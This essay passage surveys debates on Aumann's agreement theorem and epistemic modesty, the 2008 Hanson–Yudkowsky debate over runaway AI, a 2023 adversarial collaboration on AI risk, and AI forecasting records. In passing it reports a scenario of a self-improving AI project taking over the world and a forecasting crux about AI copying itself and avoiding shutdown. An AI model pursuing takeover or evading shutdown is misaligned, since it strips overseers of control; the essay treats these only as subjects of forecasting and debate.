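Suppose two people want the probability that two flipped coins both landed heads. One person sees only the first coin, which had a 60 percent chance of heads, and the other sees only the second, which is fair. Both coins are heads, so the person who saw the first says 50 percent and the person who saw the second says 60. Each can now tell that the other saw heads, because anyone who saw tails would have said zero, so both raise their estimates to 100 percent. That is higher than either original estimate, and the person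 who said 60 has moved away from the other's 50.

Yudkowsky answered that the two people disagree only until they have common knowledge of each other's estimates, so his definition does not cover them. Finney pointed out that people reach common knowledge only at the end of a process of reasoning. If one person might still revise their estimate, the other cannot be sure what it is, so it isn't common knowledge yet. Ideal Bayesians never reach common knowledge of a disagreement, so they cannot use the theorem to decide what to do in that situation. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was why he had specified human beings.

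It was also the basis of his first objection. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but someone who stays at home with the curtains drawn can also draw five maps that agree, and they will be useless. Ideal Bayesians, like the accurate mapmakers, end up agreeing because each of them tries to be accurate, without trying to agree. It does not follow that people who try to agree will become accurate.

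This shows that the theorem alone cannot justify the modest procedure, but the procedure may still be a good one, because when two maps conflict, at least one of them is wrong. Hanson replied that one can criticize a belief without knowing exactly how to correct it. If someone gives a claim a probability of 30 percent and its negation 90 percent, they have made a mistake, since the two must add up to 100. Scaling them down to 25 and 75 may not give the best numbers, but it shows that something better than 30 and 90 is available. In the same spirit, Hanson recommended a middle belief to people who disagree.

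### Who gains from averaging

Yudkowsky accepted that two people who average their probabilities always improve their average score. His second objection was that averaging may not benefit both of them. Suppose a claim is true, and one person gives it a probability of 90 percent and the other 10 percent. A standard scoring rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability each person gave to the truth, so a perfect score is zero and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

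| | Each keeps their own view | Both move to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Person at 90% | −0.11 | −0.69 |
| Person at 10% | −2.30 | −0.69 |
| Average | −1.20 | −0.69 |

Yudkowsky imagined a creationist who proposes that they both use drugs or hypnosis to make themselves 50 percent confident in natural selection. This would greatly improve their average accuracy, but all of the improvement would go to the creationist, who was wrong. If Yudkowsky cared as much about the creationist's accuracy as about his own, he ought to accept as a kindness, but the proposal would give him no reason to think creationism was any more likely to be true.

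But neither person knows which row of the table they are in. If each thinks both rows are equally likely, they expect a score of −1.20 from keeping their view and −0.69 from averaging, so averaging is also the selfish choice. Yudkowsky compared this to reasoning behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's device of choosing rules before knowing one's own place in society. Someone choosing between these two options expects a better score from averaging only if their chance of being the accurate one is below about 73 percent.

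However, they can also report their own chance of being the accurate one. Someone who puts that chance at 70 percent expects a score of −0.76 from keeping their view, −0.69 from averaging, and −0.61 from reporting 70 percent. The accurate person in the example is whoever leans toward the truth, so the chance of being that person is also the chance that the answer they favor is true. Anyone who still says 90 percent after hearing the other side out is therefore claiming a 90 percent chance of being the accurate one. Scoring rules can't determine whether that claim is justified.

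### Dreamers, creationists and a phone bill

Yudkowsky's third objection was that people are sometimes entitled to claim to be more rational than the person they disagree with, even when that person would say the same. People who are dreaming often think they are awake, but that does not mean someone who is awake should doubt it. Doubting it would only make them less accurate. Yudkowsky quoted Russell Wallace, who had argued with Finney (2005) on a mailing list over whether Wallace would have shared Yudkowsky's opinions with the same experiences. Wallace said no, because opinions also depend on things like genes. In the quoted passage, he wrote that a rock doesn't know whether it is a rock or Wallace, but this does not mean that he could have been a rock.

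Yudkowsky first turned against modesty when he considered a superintelligent AI. He had once found it reasonable that if people who feel 99 percent certain are right only 70 percent of the time, someone who feels 99 percent certain should be only 70 percent confident. Then he asked what the first superintelligence should think. Nearly everyone who had ever believed themselves superintelligent would have been a psychiatric patient who believed he was God. The machine would have a detailed and accurate model of its own mind, but a patient could claim to have one too. Yudkowsky thought it absurd that the machine should therefore wonder whether it was a patient. He thought that a person who accepts evolution might be in the same position toward a creationist, though this sounded astoundingly arrogant.

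Yudkowsky's last case was a recorded phone call in which a Verizon customer named George spent 27 minutes trying to explain to the company's staff that .002 dollars per kilobyte is a hundred times as much as .002 cents. Five levels of customer support told him he was wrong, and a floor manager cited their agreement as evidence. Yudkowsky did not believe George would have been wise to move toward their view.

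Hanson accepted that one side can sometimes be obviously right, and asked how to recognize those cases. He argued that feeling obviously right is a very unreliable sign, because people feel that way far too often. They should therefore dismiss opponents less often than they feel inclined to, unless they have reason to think they make this mistake less than others do. He grouped the psychiatric patients with parrots and chatbots, saying all were so plainly broken to so many observers that self-interest hardly affected the judgment. On creationism he accepted the middle of expert opinion, though he found it hard to say who the experts were. He thought the Verizon story had become famous because it was unusual, and that Verizon is probably usually right when it and its customers disagree.

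Carl Shulman tried to answer Hanson's question by looking for signs of reliability that don't depend on who is right. A superintelligence can perform feats that no patient can. Creationists, he said, on average know less and are less aware of cognitive biases, and the exceptions had mostly grown up under strong social pressure to believe. Their opponents can easily explain this pattern, but creationists can't. George might have had test scores showing that he was good at mathematics. The support staff were all reading from the same computer display, so five of their opinions were little more evidence than one. Conceding the point would also have set a precedent for cutting many customers' bills by 99 percent.

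Another commenter thought George could be as modest as Hanson liked and still be almost certain, if he also counted what everyone outside Verizon thinks about dollars and cents. This seems right, and it makes the case a weaker objection to modesty. Shulman's signs are harder to use in a dispute like the one between van Inwagen and David Lewis, where van Inwagen said his opponents were at least as well qualified as he was by every outward criterion. Shulman also noted that the more particulars a person takes into account, the more room they have to favor themselves. He thought that where to stop was largely an empirical question.

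Yudkowsky also doubted that people who professed modesty practiced it. He had twice seen a researcher accept that their controversial theory was probably wrong, since most of their field rejected it, and then carry on exactly as before, saying that science benefits when people pursue their own ideas. He suspected they had invented this reason to avoid changing their plans, since losing so much hope in the theory should have changed something. But he admitted that this was an argument against the people, not their view, and that he could not fully explain where the modesty argument went wrong. In practice he used his own judgment about when to be modest, knowing it might be biased.

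### The argument in 2017

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, where he stated what he took to be the rule behind the modesty argument and called it Rule M. Under Rule M, people should estimate their own reliability only from a very broad class they belong to, such as people who think they reason better than average, and ignore whatever distinguishes them from the rest of the class. If a third of the moments in which people believe they are awake occur in dreams, anyone following Rule M should think there is a 33 percent chance they are asleep. Yudkowsky objected that probability theory requires people to use all the evidence they have, including evidence about how they reason.

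Yudkowsky did think he should hesitate to contradict some people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon had disagreed over how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning costs they cannot recover. She wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. He wanted a carefully written script, and she advised against it even though she understood his reasons. He trusted his own judgment over hers and spent about two months helping to write the script, which failed. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He did not think a general rule of deferring to status or to the majority would have helped, because an outsider comparing their track records at the time would have favored him.

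Gregory Lewis defended a much stronger form of modesty that year in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He held that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other person equally well placed to judge. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons, but Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent. Over ten thousand such disagreements, the outsider would do better by splitting the difference than by siding with either person, and so would Adam and Beatrice. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) makes the same argument from symmetry, and adds that someone at 80 percent should drop to 50 or below if the person at 20 percent is at least as well placed.

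Adam might want to start from the average of 60 percent and then move up a little, because he still finds the shape of the leaves convincing. Gregory Lewis replies that Adam's 80 percent already reflects the leaves' shape, so adjusting the average for it would count his own view twice. This is a good reply as long as Adam and Beatrice have the same evidence. If they don't, the average itself can be wrong, as in Finney's coin example, which Lewis acknowledged. Two people who start at 50 percent and each reach 70 percent on independent evidence should both end up at about 84 percent.

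Philosophers use "conciliatory" for the view that a person should move toward the opinion of an equally well-placed opponent, and "steadfast" for the view that a person may keep their own. In the interview *Disagreement*, one philosopher told Richard Marshall that the case for conciliation rests on doubt about one's reliability, not one's rationality. Gregory Lewis is strongly conciliatory, and Hanson leans the same way. Van Inwagen, Shackel and Bricker are steadfast, since they thought a person could keep a belief while granting that the other side was just as well qualified. Yudkowsky is harder to place. In 2006 he wrote that he would follow the modest procedure with someone he perceived as an equal. He and Hanson differed mainly over how readily a person may decide that an opponent is not an equal.

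In his essay, Yudkowsky challenged a defender of modesty to explain why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky asked why others couldn't say the same about a view held by physicists. Gregory Lewis had a better answer. He gave less weight to the number of believers because people do not form their religious beliefs independently, and to the many theists among philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. Better-informed people tend to be atheists, but some excellent reasoners are not, so he settled on a probability of about 10 percent that God exists. This method is very different from Rule M and takes a great deal of personal judgment. Lewis conceded that in hard cases, choosing and weighting the experts starts to resemble the reasoning that modesty was supposed to replace.

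A second difficulty is that modesty is itself a minority view. Gregory Lewis found that most epistemologists and most of his cleverer friends rejected it, so a modest person should apparently give it up. He replied that many theories have problems when applied to themselves, and proposed being modest about everything except modesty. He admitted that this was inelegant, and it is the kind of exception that Yudkowsky wanted to be allowed to make.

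In the discussion of his essay, Gregory Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims. Immodest people have to believe that experts are often wrong in ways a reasonable outsider could avoid, and that outsiders can reliably tell when this has happened. He thought the rationalists had a poor record of betting against experts, with one big success on AI and little else. Another participant thought Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record. Yudkowsky said he would take modesty much more seriously if he saw its advocates outperforming other people. A reader of his essay suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament, because the combined forecast of many people beats almost every individual in these tournaments. Another replied that they also reveal people who are reliably better than the rest and who could know that they are.

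Deferring can make a group less accurate even if it makes each person more accurate. Suppose that Beatrice moves from 40 to 60 percent after hearing Adam's 80. Charlie, who would have said 40 on his own, then averages his view with their 80 and 60 and gets 60. If he had known Beatrice's original opinion, he would have got 53. One reader of Gregory Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow one after another, each person mixing their own observation with the average so far. Individual guesses were usually most accurate when that average counted for about 78 percent of the mix, but the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Lewis suggested that people tell others their impression, meaning what they would think from the arguments alone, and keep the more modest figure mostly for their own use.

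## Rationalist norms for lasting disagreement and the dispute over AI

Gregory Lewis's advice about impressions was one of several attempts to turn the theory of disagreement into practical habits. Others came from LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Overcoming Bias in 2009. Contributors to the early LessWrong wiki took Aumann's theorem to suggest that honest people who believe each other to be honest should update on each other's opinions and quickly agree. They thought people could probably only approximate this through careful discussion, except in well-functioning prediction markets, so they made good discussion a key goal of the site. Their version of the theorem omits the assumption that people share a common prior, which even honest people may not do.

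### Habits that came from the theorem

Finney treated agreement as a skill. In 2008 he advised people to practice on trivial disputes in which they had no emotional stake, with a partner who knew the theory. He thought people resist agreement because they see a disagreement as a contest and lose status by changing their minds, so he also suggested getting used to looking foolish, for instance by making frequent predictions that could turn out wrong. In one exercise he proposed, two people who disagree about which upcoming film will earn more take turns stating their probabilities without giving arguments. This is the conversation Aumann described. Another commenter replied that people had already tried similar things on the blog Black Belt Bayesian.

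Yudkowsky gave the example of a taxi ride he shared with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They found an extra twenty-dollar bill in the fare they had collected, and each thought it was probably the other's. Bostrom put the chance that it was his own at 15 percent, and Yudkowsky put the chance that it was his at 20 percent. They divided the $20 in that ratio, so Bostrom got $8.57 and Yudkowsky got $11.43. Yudkowsky thought this was the only time he had seen anyone use a method inspired by Aumann in real life.

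Separating impressions from all-things-considered beliefs has been more useful, because it prevents double counting. Suppose Alice has evidence that favors a claim by 4 to 1, and Bob has none. Both started at 50 percent, so Alice says 80 percent, and Bob trusts her and moves to 80 as well. If Alice then mistakes Bob's 80 percent for separate evidence, she will multiply 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and get 16 to 1, or 94 percent, without any new evidence. If Bob instead reports his impression of 50 percent, she stays at 80. Aumann's ideal reasoners do not need this rule, because they know enough about each other to work out how much of Bob's number came from Alice, which real people usually can't do.

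One critic in the effective altruism movement objected that all-things-considered beliefs are a poor guide to action. Suppose you think a plan has a 90 percent chance of earning $1,000, experts think it has a 10 percent chance of earning $100, and you trust yourself and the experts equally. If you average the probabilities and the payoffs separately, the plan is worth $275. If you average the two expected values, $900 and $10, it is worth $455. The second figure is right, but an all-things-considered belief about probability and payoff together also gives $455, so the example is only an argument against averaging them separately.

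*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* applies Aumann's theorem to groups in which any one member can act for everyone. If five scientists can each release a dangerous result, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one releases it. Rational people whose estimates always matched would not have this problem. The paper notes doubts about whether real groups meet the theorem's conditions, but sufficiently rational people can manage the problem without talking, much as a careful bidder at an auction takes into account that the winner has often overestimated the prize.

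### Looking for the real reason

All these proposals refer to Aumann's theorem or grew out of the argument over modesty. Other rationalist habits are less closely related to the theorem because they involve exchanging reasons, whereas Aumann's reasoners only have to exchange probabilities.

In "Is That Your True Rejection?", a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky described people who dismissed his ideas about AI because he had no doctorate. He doubted that having one would have changed their minds. He advised people to ask themselves, before raising an objection, whether an answer to it would change their minds. He also thought that when a disagreement between two rationalists continues after the first exchange, its real sources are probably hard to communicate or admit. They might be intuitions, professional habits, or pride.

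In double crux, a technique taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, both people do this at once. They look for another point they disagree on, where whoever turned out to be wrong would also change their mind about the original question. Two economists arguing about the minimum wage might find that each would switch sides if wrong about whether restaurants near a state border cut jobs after one state raised its wage. They can then look at the restaurants instead. Double crux serves the wiki's goal of careful discussion, but it needs neither a common prior nor common knowledge. Someone who had never heard of Aumann could have invented it, so the resemblance does not establish that the theorem influenced it.

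### The 2008 debate over a runaway AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky were unusually well prepared to handle a disagreement. In late 2008 they argued for weeks on Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the debate.

Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could become vastly more capable within weeks or even hours. The first project to build one might then be able to take over the world, so its goals would matter enormously.

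Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small insights spread across a large community, so a single team was unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern tools in advance would have helped them much, since such tools depend on thousands of small improvements. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world, and that the difference was how strongly each improvement helps produce the next.

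Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a lot. Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the winner of a competition pulls ahead, such as how easily competitors can copy each other. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. Hanson was not sure he understood it, and did not see why AIs would build on their successes any more than human teams of toolmakers do.

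Each then tried to explain why the other had not moved. Hanson's *Wrapping Up*, posted on December 7, set out what he saw as the key unresolved issues. He thought much depended on the size of undiscovered insights into thinking in general. He later calculated that even twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would improve it only about a millionfold, far less than Yudkowsky's scenario needed. Hanson had not seen such insights in AI research, and he remarked that the scenario flattered people who hoped to be Einsteins. He could also claim to be following his own advice about modesty, since most AI researchers and growth economists did not expect progress that fast.

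Yudkowsky offered his own guesses on December 8, in *True Sources of Disagreement*. He thought Hanson treated AIs as black boxes, like cheaper and more numerous human workers, and so missed what would change if AIs could think better. But he admitted that neither of them could see the other's real reasons.

Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky used a coin to explain how two people who both know the theorem can get stuck. Suppose he says that a fair coin came up heads with a probability of 80 percent, because his evidence favors heads by 4 to 1. Someone with separate evidence hears this and answers 25 percent, which is odds of 1 to 3. If they took his 4 to 1 at face value, their own evidence must favor tails by 12 to 1, and he should accept 25 percent. But they may think he overrates his evidence and count it as only 2 to 1. In that case their own evidence favors tails by only 6 to 1. If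 he is sure that 4 to 1 was right, he should combine it with theirs and say 40 percent. (His post said 57. When a reader noticed the slip, he called it a justified example of disagreement.)

The two now disagree about how much to discount Yudkowsky's judgment. He knows more about his own mind, but he also has a stronger motive to overrate it. Yudkowsky thought such arguments soon turn into psychoanalysis, so in practice people go back to arguing about the evidence.

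He listed three defenses people could give for a lasting disagreement, namely that the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, that this person clearly hasn't considered theirs, or that this person is clearly overconfident. He noted that creationists say all of these about scientists. Finney, who had taken much the same view in 2006, commented that people cannot respectfully agree to disagree. Another commenter thought disagreement could be reasonable as long as nobody knows how to resolve differences in priors and ways of thinking, and that a debate should aim to find those differences. Hanson answered that people can always move toward the other opinion, and that refusing to do so is irrational if it makes them less accurate on average.

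Yudkowsky had already said in June 2008 that he could not promise to enter a room with Hanson and stay until they agreed about the future of AI. He trusted Hanson, but not enough to give up his own view if Hanson still disagreed after hearing all his reasons. He suspected that Hanson did not trust him that much either. This limited trust seems to deserve more weight than either man's diagnosis of the other, because the theorem's conclusion depends on each person treating the other's refusal to move as strong evidence, and neither did.

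They debated again in person in 2011 without settling the matter. They could agree on an unpopular view, since both recommended having one's body frozen after death in the hope of later revival. Yudkowsky later argued with the AI researcher Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI would advance. The two men had trouble finding bets because they tended to make predictions about different things. Christiano extrapolated measurable trends, while Yudkowsky reasoned from the sudden success of human intelligence.

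### Eight weeks of structured argument

In 2023 researchers tested whether people could do better with more time and structure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and by video call, and looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030.

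| Median answer | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

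Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments. The researchers had chosen people for their strong disagreement, so they may have selected those least likely to change their minds. But lasting disagreement is common in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

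A lack of shared information does not seem to explain much of the gap. The researchers found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, although one reader noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's opening point, that survival requires many things to go right. New information was not expected to narrow the gap much either. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, resolving one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

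A crux can be expected to narrow a gap only if the two sides give its answer different probabilities. If both think there is a 10 percent chance that the answer will be yes, each expects both to end up, on average, where they started. As the researchers pointed out, if a single question could be expected to remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Differing priors are a more plausible explanation. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither view is strictly a prior, because both are lessons drawn from history. But if two people know the same history and draw different lessons from it, then under the theory they have different priors or at least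 one of them has reasoned badly.

The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics thought were usually a poor guide to the future. The reliability of each step matters greatly, since a five-step argument holds 59 percent of the time if each step has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, but only 8 percent of the time if each has a 60 percent chance. One reader asked whether the concerned participants favored such arguments on every subject or only on AI, where they might be attached to the conclusion. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory.

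The participants also treated some people's opinions as better evidence than others'. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Yet both groups had hardly changed their views after eight weeks of learning what the other side thought. This suggests that much of the gap reflects distrust of how the other side reasons, though the study's results don't distinguish this from a difference in priors.

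One proposal is to judge a group's view by how its members came to hold it. If they started with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research, outsiders have reason to move toward their view. If they held unusual opinions from the beginning, their agreement is weaker evidence. A modest outsider would still have to choose how to average the two final probabilities. The arithmetic mean gives about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7 percent.

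### Track records

Hanson and Gregory Lewis wanted people to judge reliability by something other than their own feeling of being right, and a forecasting record is an obvious choice. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Progress that the leaders expected in six months typically took between six and 18 months.

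Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Experts also made very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, but he correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

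An earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, shows the same pattern on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
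| Score reached on the QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four tests all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single test, which would favor the experts by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1. If they were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. Todd's comparison has the same weakness, since he traced many of his own errors to not knowing whether a speedup that began in 2024 would last.

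Across all 38 questions answered so far, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, which supports the modest practice of averaging. But averaging cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so it could not have corrected for nearly everyone underestimating how fast AI would progress.

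The speed of AI progress is relevant to the risk of catastrophe. The skeptics relied partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly, which they now have reason to trust less, at least for AI. But both groups already expected very capable AI by 2100. They also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Benchmark scores and revenue are little evidence about any of these questions.

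In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and views of long-term risk were also all close to zero. This is only weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, since the participants differed little in accuracy and few of the questions were about AI. The absence of a catastrophe so far also does little to settle the disagreement. If the concerned group's 20 percent were spread evenly over the years to 2100, only about 1 percentage point would fall between the study and the end of 2026.

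Someone who defers to whoever forecast AI progress best must still choose among people who disagree about the danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 25 percent, though for a different event and period. Superforecasters may have learned from their errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median forecast was that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

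Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. The institute has begun using a group of these systems to estimate the chance of AI catastrophe. Alexander notes that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on less traditional questions. The AI systems' records, like those of the superforecasters, therefore don't establish how accurate they are about AI catastrophe.
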